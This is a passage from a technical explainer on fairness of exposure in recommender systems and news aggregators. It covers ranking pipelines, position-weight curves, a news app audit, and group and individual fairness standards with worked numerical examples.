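# Balanced exposure in recommender systems and news aggregation: definitions, causes of imbalance and measured gaps between groups

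## How recommenders and news aggregators hand out exposure

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and ranks them for a particular user. The items may be posts, videos, songs, job adverts or news articles. Users see only a small fraction of what a large service holds, so the ranking strongly influences which musicians earn royalties, which employers find applicants and which newspapers find readers. Balanced exposure is the idea that a service should spread this visibility evenly across groups. Researchers use the term in at least three senses, and a service can do well on one while doing badly on another.

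### From millions of items to one screen

Most large recommenders follow roughly the same five steps. They gather candidate items, predict how the user will react to each one, rank them, show the top-ranked ones, and log what the user does next.

Recommenders first gather a limited set of candidates because running a detailed prediction on every item would take too much computation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes narrowing potentially millions of items to about 500. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the 2023 system of the social network X, formerly Twitter, collected roughly 1,500 posts each time a user opened the main feed, about half of them from accounts the user followed.

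X is the easiest large platform to describe in detail because it has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 version handles a reply written by a paying subscriber when the viewer does not follow the author. The system gathers about 1,700 posts and finds the reply through one of about 35 sources outside the viewer's network. Fixed rules then remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, and posts the viewer has already seen. For each remaining post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like, repost or answer it, and a weighted sum of these becomes the post's score. This is called ranking by predicted engagement, where engagement means users' recorded reactions. The code then multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post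 is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score. These are the default values in the code, and X can run the live system with others. Finally, the system mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and about twenty other kinds of insert.

X released a newer version in January 2026 with a different prediction model, but the score is still a weighted sum of predictions. Facebook's main feed works similarly. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a system that uses signals about a user's past behaviour to predict which content that user will find valuable, and places that content higher.

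Recommender systems use logs of users' past feedback to predict what they will like. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, divides this feedback into explicit feedback, such as star ratings, and implicit feedback, such as clicks and purchases, from which the system has to guess what people like. One common method, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again, and recommends what similar users chose. Another, content-based filtering, recommends items similar to those a user has already picked.

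Each of these steps, even the routine-looking ones, affects how much exposure an item gets. A post that never makes it into the 1,700 has no chance of being shown, however even-handed the ranking formula is. A local newspaper can lose most of its audience at the gathering stage, and a study that examines only the ranking would miss that loss.

### How a news aggregator differs

A news aggregator selects and ranks articles from many publishers, using editors, algorithms or both. It may follow the same five steps as a social feed, but it draws on publishers rather than friends and strangers, and editors may place some articles by hand. Even when they don't, the software reflects editorial decisions. Weber and Kosterich's study of 59 open-source news apps, described by Bekavac and Mayer, found these decisions built into the routines that filter, sort and rank stories.

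News aggregators also tend to give readers several ways to reach an article. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined a mobile news app where readers could find articles through a personal recommendation list, a block of headlines, a tab for a subject such as sport, the home feed, search, a notification, or a link from another article. Headline blocks accounted for 65.4% of the clicks. It makes some sense to speak of "the feed" on X, but interpreting a study of a news app requires knowing which of these routes it measured and what happened on the others.

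### Exposure and position weights

Exposure is the chance that a user sees an item. A service can't observe this directly, so researchers estimate it from records of whether and where the service showed the item. Position matters because people usually start at the top of a list and many stop early. *Beyond Exposure* (2026), a paper on how rankings affect sellers' income, models this as a probability that a user examines an item, which usually falls with each step down the list.

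A position weight puts a number on that fall. The most common formula is

weight = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

so the first place gets 1 / log₂(2) = 1, the third gets 1 / log₂(4) = 0.50, and so on. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, took this curve over from a standard measure of search quality and used it to define exposure. For every rank, multiply the chance that the system puts the item there by the weight of that rank, then add up the results. An article that half of all users find in first place and the other half in sixth has an exposure of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68. The definition has lasted, and *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) still uses it in the same form.

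The curve itself is a convention, however, and there are others. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, also describe a curve for a user who sees each further item with exponentially falling probability. If that user has an even chance of carrying on after each item, the weights drop much faster:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
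| Logarithmic weight | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Weight if half the users stop after each item | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Sixth place gets more than a third of first place's exposure on one curve and about a thirtieth on the other. The choice of curve can therefore make an exposure gap, the measured difference in exposure between two groups, look mild or enormous without any change in how the service treats either group. Singh and Joachims point out that values estimated by experiment on the service itself can replace the assumed curve. This is clearly better where possible, but outside researchers rarely have the necessary access.

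Both curves also assume a plain list. Many services use grids or rows that scroll sideways, and even in a list some items stand out. Earlier experiments cited in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) found that a visually striking item draws more attention than expected from its position.

### Wanting, showing, noticing and clicking

Exposure is an estimate of what a reader noticed. A news app's logs normally don't record this, though they do record what she said she wanted, what the app showed her and what she clicked. These four things are easy to confuse, but they can all differ. For example, a reader might tell the app that she wants politics and science, get a list of ten articles, look at four of them and open one about football.

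Clicks are the most tempting substitute because every service has them. In the model that Singh and Joachims use, the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at the item times the chance that the item is relevant to her. Suppose an article that half of readers would care about is in first place, where everyone looks, and one that 90% would care about is in fifth, where 39% look. The first article gets clicks from 50% of readers and the second from about 35% (0.39 × 0.9), so the less relevant article appears more popular. Clicks can also miss attention. Ekstrand and colleagues note that a headline may tell a news reader everything she needed, so she gets value from the item without a click being logged.

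Park shows how much these things differ in practice. The study is an audit, which tests a system's behaviour from its outputs or logs. It covers ordinary use of one mobile news app from January to June 2026, with data from 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 logged recommendations and 17,512 clicks.

Users' stated interests predicted their main interest fairly well but their other interests poorly. Among the 698 users with both a profile and usable clicks, the subject they clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. However, swapping the profiles at random between users still gives 62%, because so many people name the same popular subjects.

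The link between recommendations and clicks was weaker. For 11,440 clicks, the app had logged a recommendation list for the same user on the same day, and that list contained the clicked article 11.29% of the time. Park calculated that a list of the same length, drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day, would have contained the article 9.13% of the time. The difference of 2.16 percentage points is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 4.37) but small. A list of the articles the app recommended most to other users that day would have contained the clicked article 9.52% of the time. An assessment of this app's balance based on its personal recommendation lists would therefore cover at most about one in nine of these clicks.

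People's clicks were also more concentrated by subject than their recommendations. In the raw data, the largest subject took 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks. Part of that gap is an artefact, because users have fewer clicks than recommendations, and four clicks can't cover ten subjects. Park therefore randomly cut each user's recommendations down to the number of clicks and measured again, using a concentration index that adds up the squared share of each subject (1 means that everything falls in one subject, 0.5 means an even split between two). Among the 251 users with enough data, clicks were still more concentrated, by 0.082, which is about the increase from a 50:50 split between two subjects to a 70:30 split. This difference is much smaller than the raw figures suggest, and on another measure of variety, entropy, it almost vanishes for users with ten or more clicks.

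Most clicks came through the headline blocks, and the app kept no full record of what those blocks displayed. The clicks are therefore not enough to conclude that readers narrowed their own reading while the app offered them variety. If the blocks displayed mostly politics, readers who clicked mostly on politics were choosing from what they were shown.

The logs have other limits. They record that the app generated a list, but not whether the user scrolled to it. They don't give the order of events within a day, so some "recommended" articles may have entered the list after the click. A click means only that an article was opened, and the user may not have read it. The articles have subject and publisher labels but no political ones, so the audit can't measure whether anyone saw both sides of an argument. Because Park observed ordinary use and changed nothing, the figures can't show what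 the recommendations caused. They also come from one app, and Park doesn't expect them to hold elsewhere.

### Whose exposure, and balanced how

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, distinguished the consumers who receive recommendations from the providers who supply the items and gain when somebody picks them. Most later work on fairness in recommendation keeps this distinction, which gives two kinds of group. Source groups, such as local newspapers, women musicians or conservative accounts, are sets of items or providers that share a trait. User groups are sets of people who receive recommendations and share a trait such as sex, age, race or party.

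Fairness can matter on both sides at once. In Burke's example, the operators of a home rental site might want minority applicants to see properties of the same quality as white applicants do, and minority landlords to get well-qualified tenants as often as white landlords do. The same person can also be on either side. A job seeker is a user when a job site suggests vacancies to her, and an item when a recruiter searches for candidates.

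Whether a service is balanced involves three separate questions: does each source group get its share of exposure, does each user group get equal access to the same items, and does each user group get a mixture? Ekstrand and colleagues include all three in their list of fairness concerns about news: whether journalists with different perspectives get fair visibility, whether the service works equally well for readers in different places and demographic groups, and whether readers receive a balanced set of stories.

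A hypothetical news app shows how the answers differ. It has equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning readers, half of the available articles lean each way, and every reader sees ten articles, all equally prominent. In this example, a side gets its fair share if it receives half of all exposure, and a reader gets a mixture if three of their ten articles come from the other side.

| Feed | Left readers see | Right readers see | Fair share for each source group? | Equal access for each user group? | Mixture for each user group? |
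|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side only | 10 left | 10 right | Yes | No | No |
| Mostly own side | 7 left, 3 right | 3 left, 7 right | Yes | No | Yes |
| One side for everybody | 10 left | 10 left | No | Yes | No |
| Same mix for everybody | 5 left, 5 right | 5 left, 5 right | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first feed is almost a perfect echo chamber, but adding up exposure by source would not reveal the problem. The second fails only on equal access, and whether that question matters more than the others depends on the item. Many people would not call unequal access to right-leaning articles a failure, since readers want different things. But if the articles were adverts for well-paid jobs and the two groups of readers were men and women, the same 7-to-3 split would look like discrimination.

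Even the last row is less reliable than it looks, because what counts as a fair share depends on the baseline. So does amplification, the percentage by which a kind of content is more frequent in an algorithmic feed than in that baseline. The result also depends on how the groups are defined. If all ten articles come from two national papers, one on each side, the app passes every test of left-right balance, but local papers get no exposure. Burke notes more generally that a service can give every user a varied list by recommending the same "diverse" items to everyone, which doesn't help providers whose items aren't on the list.

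## Fair shares of exposure for groups of sources

To judge whether a source group gets its fair share, researchers first need a number for what the group receives. The usual choice is group exposure, the average exposure of the group's items. In a fixed list this is the mean of their position weights:

E(G) = (sum of the position weights of G's items) / (number of items in G)

Averaging stops a group's size from affecting the comparison, since a publisher with 200 articles would normally get more total exposure than one with ten. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) note in *Equity of Attention* that adding up the scores of all a brand's or website's items would give bigger organisations more exposure. They treat whether that is fair as a policy question.

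Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six job applicants, but their example would also work with six articles from two newspapers, A and B. An item's relevance is the chance that a user finds it relevant, so a relevance of 0.81 means that 81% of users would.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Relevance | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
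| Position weight | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Group A's items have a mean relevance of 0.80 and a mean exposure of 0.71, while group B's have a mean relevance of 0.77 and a mean exposure of 0.39. On average, B's items are 96% as relevant as A's but get 55% as much exposure.

This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. Sorting by relevance gives users the most value under any position weights that fall from the top down, and a list has to put near-ties in some order. But position weights fall much faster than relevance does, so items with nearly equal relevance can get very different exposure.

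### Three rival standards

Singh and Joachims define three standards a service could adopt. R(G) is the average relevance of the items in group G, and C(G) is their average chance of a click. An item's chance of a click is its exposure times its relevance.

| Standard | Condition | How often A's three items must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | E(A) = E(B) | 50% |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | E(A) / R(A) = E(B) / R(B) | about 53% |
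| Clicks proportional to relevance | C(A) / R(A) = C(B) / R(B) | about 50% |

No single order of the six items meets any of these exactly. The nearest that one list gets to equal exposure is to put one group in places 1, 5 and 6, which still leaves a gap of 0.06. The way out is a randomised ranking, which draws the order by chance, with set probabilities, each time somebody opens the page. If A's block comes first with probability p and B's block comes first otherwise, then

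E(A) = 0.39 + 0.32p and E(B) = 0.71 − 0.32p

At p = 0.5, both groups get an exposure of 0.55. At p = 0.53, group A gets 0.56 and group B gets 0.54, so their exposure is in the same ratio as their relevance.

The click standard leads back to a 50% share of exposure because clicks already depend on relevance. If two groups get equal exposure, their clicks will be roughly proportional to their relevance. If exposure is itself proportional to relevance, then relevance counts twice, and clicks will be roughly proportional to its square. A service that wants each group's clicks to be proportional to its relevance should therefore aim for close to equal exposure.

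Singh and Joachims call these standards demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact, after terms from discrimination law and earlier fairness research. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) object that the exposure a system gives to providers is an impact, not a treatment. They rename the disparate treatment measure "exposed utility ratio" and the disparate impact measure "realized utility ratio".

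The choice between standards hardly matters in the six-item example, because 50% and 53% are nearly the same policy, but it matters a great deal when the groups differ widely in relevance. Singh and Joachims consider the same list with A scoring 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and B scoring 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Equal exposure ignores relevance, so it requires the same mixture as before, and about half the items users see are useless to them. If the value of a list is the sum of each item's relevance times its position weight, equal exposure now reduces that value by about 21%, compared with 0.4% in the original example.

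Also, no ranking of these six items can make exposure proportional to relevance. Group A is about 40 times as relevant as group B, but even if A's items always rank above B's, A gets only 1.8 times B's exposure (0.71 / 0.39). Singh and Joachims suggest adding items from neither group, or more from A, which pushes B's items further down and widens the range of possible exposure ratios.

They also tried the standards on real news articles, 15 from one source and 10 from another, using readers' relevance ratings. Sorting by relevance put the second source's first article in fifth place. Equal exposure moved it up to first or second. Proportional exposure changed very little, because the relevance ranking was already almost proportional. A critic and a defender of the relevance ranking could therefore each cite a reasonable standard while disagreeing about whether the second source deserved less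 exposure.

### How a linear programme finds the ranking

Swapping two blocks works for six items, but real lists have more groups, uneven group sizes and overlapping scores. Searching every order soon becomes impractical, since 6 items have 720 orders and 20 have more than two quintillion. Singh and Joachims avoid the search by using a table of probabilities, P, in which P(i, j) is the chance that item i appears in place j. For six items, the table has 36 unknowns.

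The exposure of item i is then the sum over places of P(i, j) times the weight of place j. The value to users is the sum of every item's exposure times its relevance. Both are linear, meaning that they only multiply the unknowns by fixed numbers and add them up, and so are all three fairness conditions. This makes the task a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and exactly:

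- choose P to maximise the value to users
- make each row of P sum to 1, because every item goes somewhere
- make each column sum to 1, because every place holds one item
- keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1
- impose the chosen fairness condition, for example E(A) − E(B) = 0

The result is a table, but a website has to display a list. Under the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any table whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted mixture of fixed rankings. For N items, the mixture needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings, or 26 for six items. The service draws one of these rankings at random, using the weights as probabilities, and shows it. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity so that the order doesn't change when the same person repeats a search.

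For equal exposure in the six-item example, the programme does better than swapping blocks. One optimal solution alternates the groups, showing A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3 half of the time and B1, A1, B2, A2, B3, A3 the other half. This reduces the list's value to users by 0.43%, compared with 0.55% for the block swap. It also halves the exposure gap between the groups within each list, from 0.32 to 0.16.

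The gap inside each list matters because a randomised ranking is fair only on average. Ekstrand and colleagues note that some settings, such as lists of job candidates for a recruiter, may need every list to be fair. An employer who hires once sees one list, and it doesn't help group B that another employer saw the opposite order. Some rules for such cases apply to each list separately. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, give the example of an admissions officer who interviews applicants in ranked order and wants the sexes represented proportionally at every cut-off, such as the top two and the top three. These rules are stricter than requiring fairness on average, but they count people above a cut-off and don't account for how much exposure each place gives.

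### Fair shares for single items

Allocating exposure by group average can leave a lot of inequality within each group. In the alternating solution above, the top item of each group gets an exposure of 0.82 and the third gets 0.37, although their relevance differs by only 0.02. B had the same complaint against A at the start. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this and note that their method also works with groups of one item each.

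Biega and colleagues start from single items. Their standard, equity of attention, requires that over a long series of rankings each item's accumulated attention (their word for exposure) is proportional to its accumulated relevance. They rescale both quantities so that they share a common total, and measure

unfairness = sum over all items of |accumulated attention − accumulated relevance|

If a site shows the six-item list in the same order every time, unfairness grows by about 0.30 with each showing and reaches 1.82 after six. If the items rotate so that each occupies every place once, unfairness after six showings is 0.11. It isn't zero because rotation gives every item equal attention, but the items aren't quite equally relevant.

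A site can't plan the whole series because it doesn't know which searches will come next. Biega and colleagues therefore track how much attention each item has received and how much it deserves. At each new search, they assign items to places to shrink the total gap between the two. The new list must keep at least a set share of the original's quality score, which stops the method from promoting an item that has received too little attention but is a bad match. Finding the best assignment is an integer programme, which is similar to a linear programme except that each item must go wholly into one place.

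They tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance and repeating one search 20,000 times per city. They first assumed that the top listing gets all the attention. Under plain relevance ranking, unfairness grew steadily. With no limit on how much ranking quality could be lost, the method brought unfairness back near zero each time every listing had had its turn at the top, which takes 3,944 searches in Boston. That wait may be acceptable for a flat that is still available a month later, but a news article would be out of date long before its turn. When the rankings varied between seven kinds of rating, such as cleanliness and location, the method did well even with no loss of quality allowed, because many listings tied at the top and could swap places without lowering quality.

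In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) warn that a system that adds up exposure across different searches may make up for an item's shortfall in searches where the item doesn't belong. A local paper that has had too little exposure in searches about city politics gains little from appearing in searches about football. The researchers therefore judge each information need separately and require that items of the same relevance grade get equal expected exposure, which is the average exposure over all the orders that a randomised ranking might produce.

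The target is what an ideal system would deliver if it put higher grades above lower ones and shuffled the items within each grade. The measure of failure is the squared distance from that target:

loss = Σ (e − t)² = Σ e² − 2 Σ et + Σ t²

where e is an item's expected exposure and t its target. The first term shrinks as exposure spreads out more evenly, and the second grows as more exposure goes to relevant items, so the formula shows directly how the two aims compete. Suppose all six items share one grade. Each then has a target of 0.55, and the loss is 0.29 for the fixed list, 0.22 for the alternating one and zero for a complete shuffle. The complete shuffle costs users only 0.77% of the list's value.

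The targets depend on how relevance is graded. If A's items fall just above a cut-off and B's just below, the targets become 0.71 and 0.39, so the gap that first looked like a problem is now the ideal. With six separate grades, the fixed list itself meets the targets exactly. Grading coarsely means deciding which differences in relevance are too small to deserve different exposure. That seems sensible, but somebody has to defend the cut-offs.

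Diaz and colleagues also compared two ways of randomising an existing ranking. One draws items one at a time, without replacement, with a probability that rises with each item's score. The other swaps random pairs and ignores scores. Across several search systems and two film recommenders, drawing by score kept more relevance at every level of inequality. Training a model directly on expected exposure improved its overall trade-off by 3.9% compared with training it on relevance and randomising afterwards. Because this gain is modest, a service with good relevance scores could get most of the benefit by adding randomness to its existing ranking.

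### Is relevance the same as merit?

All of these standards except equal exposure assume that relevance measures what an item deserves. Singh and Joachims mention in a footnote that group A's advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, which would account for the entire 0.03. If so, making exposure proportional to relevance would still disadvantage women because of that bias, though less than the original ranking did.

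Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, suspect that researchers adopted relevance as a measure of worth mainly because it was convenient. Search engineers developed it to put useful results first, not to measure worth. It is also unclear whose interests relevance should reflect. A job seeker gains from being seen by employers likely to hire her, while an employer wants to see people who are qualified and likely to stay.

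One proposal is that relevance scores should meet five criteria before anyone uses them to distribute exposure: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. In simulations, scores inferred from clicks did not meet the last two. Users click mainly on items near the top, so accurate scores may not exist for most other items, and the scores a system has may not support claims such as "this group is 4% more relevant". Engagement data has other biases, which feed back into later rankings.

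Comparability matters because rescaling relevance scores can reverse which group appears to be favoured. Many engineers rescale scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In the six-item example, this keeps the order and relative spacing of the scores but changes average relevance to 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. Before rescaling, the fixed list gave A 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as B. Afterwards it gives A less than half as much as B, so A appears underexposed. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, added a constant to every relevance score in real data about Wikipedia articles and found the same kind of reversal for two of five searches.

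One way to make relevance scores comparable is to give them a fixed meaning. If 0.77 means that 77% of users find an item relevant, then zero means that nobody does, and rescaling the scores would change that meaning. Balagopalan and colleagues call for calibrated probabilities of this kind, and Schumacher and colleagues recommend leaving the original scores unprocessed. Calibration doesn't help with prejudice, because a well-calibrated score still reflects what biased employers want.

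Another reply, from Biega and colleagues, is to give everyone equal attention when the scores look biased and nobody can confidently correct them. In the six-item example this loses almost nothing and seems clearly right, but in general it replaces one assumption about merit with another, that the groups deserve equal exposure on average. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) gives a counterexample: a ranking by height will favour men, and the difference is justified. Raj and Ekstrand suggest using equal-exposure measures more cautiously, to detect gaps that may point to unfair relevance data. A large gap is then a reason to examine the scores, and what to do about it remains open. Fairness always rests on some framework of values, as Zehlike and colleagues point out, so no measure can establish whether A's 0.03 is merit.

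### Do the position weights matter?

On the steeper of the two curves described earlier, where half of the remaining users stop after each item, groups A and B get exposure of 0.58 and 0.07. That is a ratio of 8 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1 on the logarithmic curve. The remedy depends much less on the curve. Swapping the blocks half the time equalises exposure under any curve, because each group spends the same time in each half of the list. Exposure proportional to relevance requires A to come first 51% of the time on the steeper curve and 53% on the logarithmic one. A service that doesn't know its position weights can therefore still choose a reasonable split for near-ties.

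This works only if exposure depends on position alone. If a list contains a visually striking item, the exposure its items receive is unknown. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* proposes a method called FELIX, which uses the fact that the same table of probabilities can usually be split into fixed rankings in more than one way. FELIX searches for a mixture in which few lists contain a striking item. In tests, it greatly reduced the number of these lists with no drop in usefulness or fairness. It requires advance knowledge of which features make an item stand out.

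### Is exposure what sources want?

Sources usually want exposure because it can lead to sales, subscriptions or job offers. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, list several ways equal exposure can fail to deliver these. Employers may look at women's profiles and still discriminate against them. Early exposure can lead to more exposure, because the first clicks raise an item's later rank. Links such as "you may also like" send extra visitors to some items and not others. A rule that gives each item a share of exposure also gives providers a reason to post copies of the same item.

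Timing is probably the most serious of these problems for news. Suppose that a unit of exposure is worth 1 in a story's first hour and 0.5 in its second, and that A's articles come first in the first hour and B's in the second. Both groups have a mean exposure of 0.55 over the two hours, but the total value of that exposure is 0.91 for A and 0.75 for B, so A gets 21% more value from an equal split.

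*Beyond Exposure* bases a new standard on this objection. It defines a provider's income as exposure multiplied by what a unit of exposure is worth at that moment, and requires accumulated income to be proportional to relevance. Li and colleagues built an algorithm for this and tested it in environments calibrated on real advertising and shopping logs. It distributed income more fairly than methods designed to make exposure fair, while its rankings stayed about as useful. The tests were partly synthetic, and the method needs an estimate of what exposure is worth. A shop can get this estimate from its sales, but a news aggregator would have to know what a reader is worth to each newspaper at each hour, which publishers may not want to disclose.

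*Equity vs. Equality* (2026) takes the objection further. Existing standards assume that all providers benefit equally from exposure, and the paper proposes to take their individual needs into account. This is attractive where needs differ, as between a new band and a famous one, but needs are harder for an outsider to check than exposure. Although exposure is a poor proxy for what sources want, anyone with a record of the lists can estimate it, so I expect it to remain the standard measure in audits.

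### How exposure metrics mislead

Even when its premises are sound, the exposure ratio can show an advantage where none exists. Suppose a list has two equally relevant items, one from group A and one from group B, and a coin toss decides their order. The position weights are 1 and 0.63, so the exposure ratio of B to A is 0.63 when A is on top and 1.58 when B is. The average is about 1.11, which suggests that B has an advantage. The ratio of A to B also averages 1.11, so each group seems to be ahead of the other. Schumacher and colleagues use a two-item list to prove that the exposure ratio fails a basic test, that random rankings of equally relevant items should come out as fair on average.

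The problem arises when people compute a ratio for each list and then average the ratios, and it is easy to fix. The exposure difference is +0.37 or −0.37 and averages zero. The logarithm of the ratio, which Raj and Ekstrand use, also averages zero. Averaging each group's exposure over all the lists before taking the ratio gives exactly 1. Singh and Joachims define exposure as an average over the randomised ranking, so their ratio avoids the problem.

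The difference is also flawed, because its range depends on the sizes of the groups. If B has one item out of six and it comes last, the difference is −0.23. If B has five of the six items and A's only item comes first, it is −0.54. Both are the worst possible result for B, but the first score is less than half the size of the second. Schumacher and colleagues warn that a ranking can push a very small minority to the bottom and still score close to fair. Scores also drift towards fair as lists get longer, so comparing a list of 20 with a list of 500 means little. Of the eleven metrics they tested, only one gave the same worst score for all list lengths and group sizes. It counts how often an item from one group ranks above an item from the other, but it gives a swap at the bottom of the list as much weight as a swap at the top.

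Chance can also cause false alarms. A random shuffle of the six items puts all of A's items on top one time in 20, so a single list with a gap of 0.32 is weak evidence of unfair ranking. *hyperFA\*IR* describes a family of metrics that account for chance by comparing a ranking with what a specified random process would produce.

Group exposure also doesn't depend on which members of a group get the good places. Reversing the order within each group, so that A3 and B3 lead the alternating lists and A1 and B1 come last, leaves both groups at 0.55. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore reports exposure together with an error score for each group, which counts the wrongly ordered pairs that include a member of that group. This score would detect the reversal, but it requires true skill scores, which raises the question of merit again.

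Sums over items can similarly hide one that is treated badly. *What's in a Query* (2025) criticizes the accumulated measure of Biega and colleagues for this, and looks at the worst case instead of the total. Rampisela examined fairness measures for individual items more broadly, corrected some of their flaws and argued that others can't be resolved.

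## Equal reach across groups of users

A service can give every source group a fair share of exposure and still give its users very unequal access. Suppose a job site shows ten equally prominent listings to each of its 100 male and 100 female users. Each man sees eight listings for well-paid jobs, and each woman sees two. Of the 2,000 listings shown, 1,000 are for well-paid jobs (800 shown to men and 200 to women), so well-paid and low-paid jobs each get half of all exposure. Men and women also see 1,000 listings each, but men see four times as many for well-paid jobs.

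Equal reach requires that members of different user groups have equal chances of seeing content that matters to them. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the example of recommending high-paying jobs to both men and women. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) suggests a stricter version, in which a user's gender doesn't influence job recommendations at all. A site that showed men and women equally well-paid jobs in different fields would meet the looser version but not the stricter one.

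Much of the research on fairness to users measures the quality of recommendations rather than equal reach. *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (2022) describes a common goal in this work as ensuring that no group gets a systematically less useful service than others. If researchers judge usefulness by clicks, a job site could meet this goal while showing women low-paid jobs and men well-paid ones, as long as it predicts both groups' clicks equally accurately.

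### Six exposure standards

*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) defines six standards that measure what people see. They extend the expected-exposure method of Diaz and colleagues, which compares each item's exposure with a target. Each standard makes this comparison for one of three audiences (individual users, groups of users or all users) and for either individual items or groups of items.

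The group-to-group standard, GG-F, is the one that matters most for the job site:

GG-F = 1 / (M × N) × Σ_U Σ_D [ Σ_{i in U} Σ_{j in D} p(i|U) × p(j|D) × (E_ij − E*_ij) ]²

Here M is the number of user groups and N is the number of item groups. E_ij is the exposure of item j to user i, and E*_ij is the target. The weights p(i|U) and p(j|D) are usually equal within each group, though they can reflect how much a person uses the service or how popular an item is. The formula averages the deviations from target for each pair of user group U and item group D, squares each average, and takes the mean over all pairs. The ideal value is zero. Because the formula averages before squaring, too much exposure for one member of a group can cancel out too little for another.

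Suppose the job site has ten well-paid jobs and ten low-paid ones, all of them suit everyone equally, and the site redraws each person's list at every visit. The target for every person and every job is then 0.5. A man has a 0.8 chance of seeing each well-paid job and a 0.2 chance of seeing each low-paid one, and a woman has the reverse. Each of the four pairs of a user group and a job group is therefore 0.3 above or below the target, so GG-F is 0.3² = 0.09.

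The table gives all six scores for this feed and three others. In the second feed, half of the men and half of the women see mostly well-paid jobs. In the third, both sexes see five well-paid jobs out of ten, but men see mostly engineering jobs and women mostly healthcare. In the fourth, everyone sees eight well-paid jobs.

| Standard | Well-paid jobs mostly to men | Well-paid jobs mostly to half of each sex | Equal pay, different fields | Mostly well-paid jobs for all |
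|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user, individual item (II-F) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Individual user, item group (IG-F) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| User group, individual item (GI-F) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| User group, item group (GG-F) | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| All users, individual item (AI-F) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| All users, item group (AG-F) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

These feeds score the same under the individual standard, and neither all-user standard detects the gap between men and women. Wu and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example of four candidates and four jobs.

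GG-F measures distance from a target, not the difference between user groups, so it gives the first and last feeds the same score even though men and women see identical listings in the last one. Subtracting AG-F fixes this. If the user groups are the same size and have the same targets, GG-F minus AG-F equals the variance in exposure between them, which is 0.09 for the first feed and zero for the last. Reporting the gap directly is simpler. In the first feed, men's exposure to well-paid jobs is 0.8 and women's is 0.2, a gap of 0.6.

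Meeting II-F perfectly means meeting the other five as well, since every deviation is then zero. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Fairness in Recommendation* that neither individual nor group fairness implies the other, but they mean a different individual standard, which compares similar people with each other. A site could meet that standard by treating all men alike and all women alike, and still treat the men better. Wu and colleagues rule this out by comparing each person with a fixed target.

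Real systems never reach zero, so the choice of standard matters. Wu and colleagues scored 15 film recommenders, each at seven levels of randomness, and found that the ranking of systems by II-F typically agreed little with the rankings by the other standards. When they trained a recommender on II-F and GG-F with equal weights, GG-F improved significantly on both of their film datasets, with no significant loss in II-F or ranking quality. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared other procedures and found that they did not consistently make recommendations less useful, but only a few substantially reduced unfairness.

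The target is the weakest part of the method, because it inherits any bias in the relevance scores. If a site infers relevance from past clicks, women's target for well-paid jobs may fall to 0.2 and men's rise to 0.8. GG-F then drops from 0.09 to zero, even though no user's list has changed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the exposure from a completely random ranking may be a better target for GG-F. In this example, that would return the target to 0.5 and GG-F to 0.09.

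### What if the groups want different things?

The main objection to equal reach is that people's preferences differ, and a recommender is supposed to respond to them. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which equal treatment makes everyone worse off. Three equally qualified students each want an interview with a different employer. A rule that similar people must get similar chances forbids giving each student their first choice. The rule may also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because the easiest way to treat everybody alike is to give everybody what the majority prefers.

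One reply is to compare only people with the same qualifications. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, define conditional parity as

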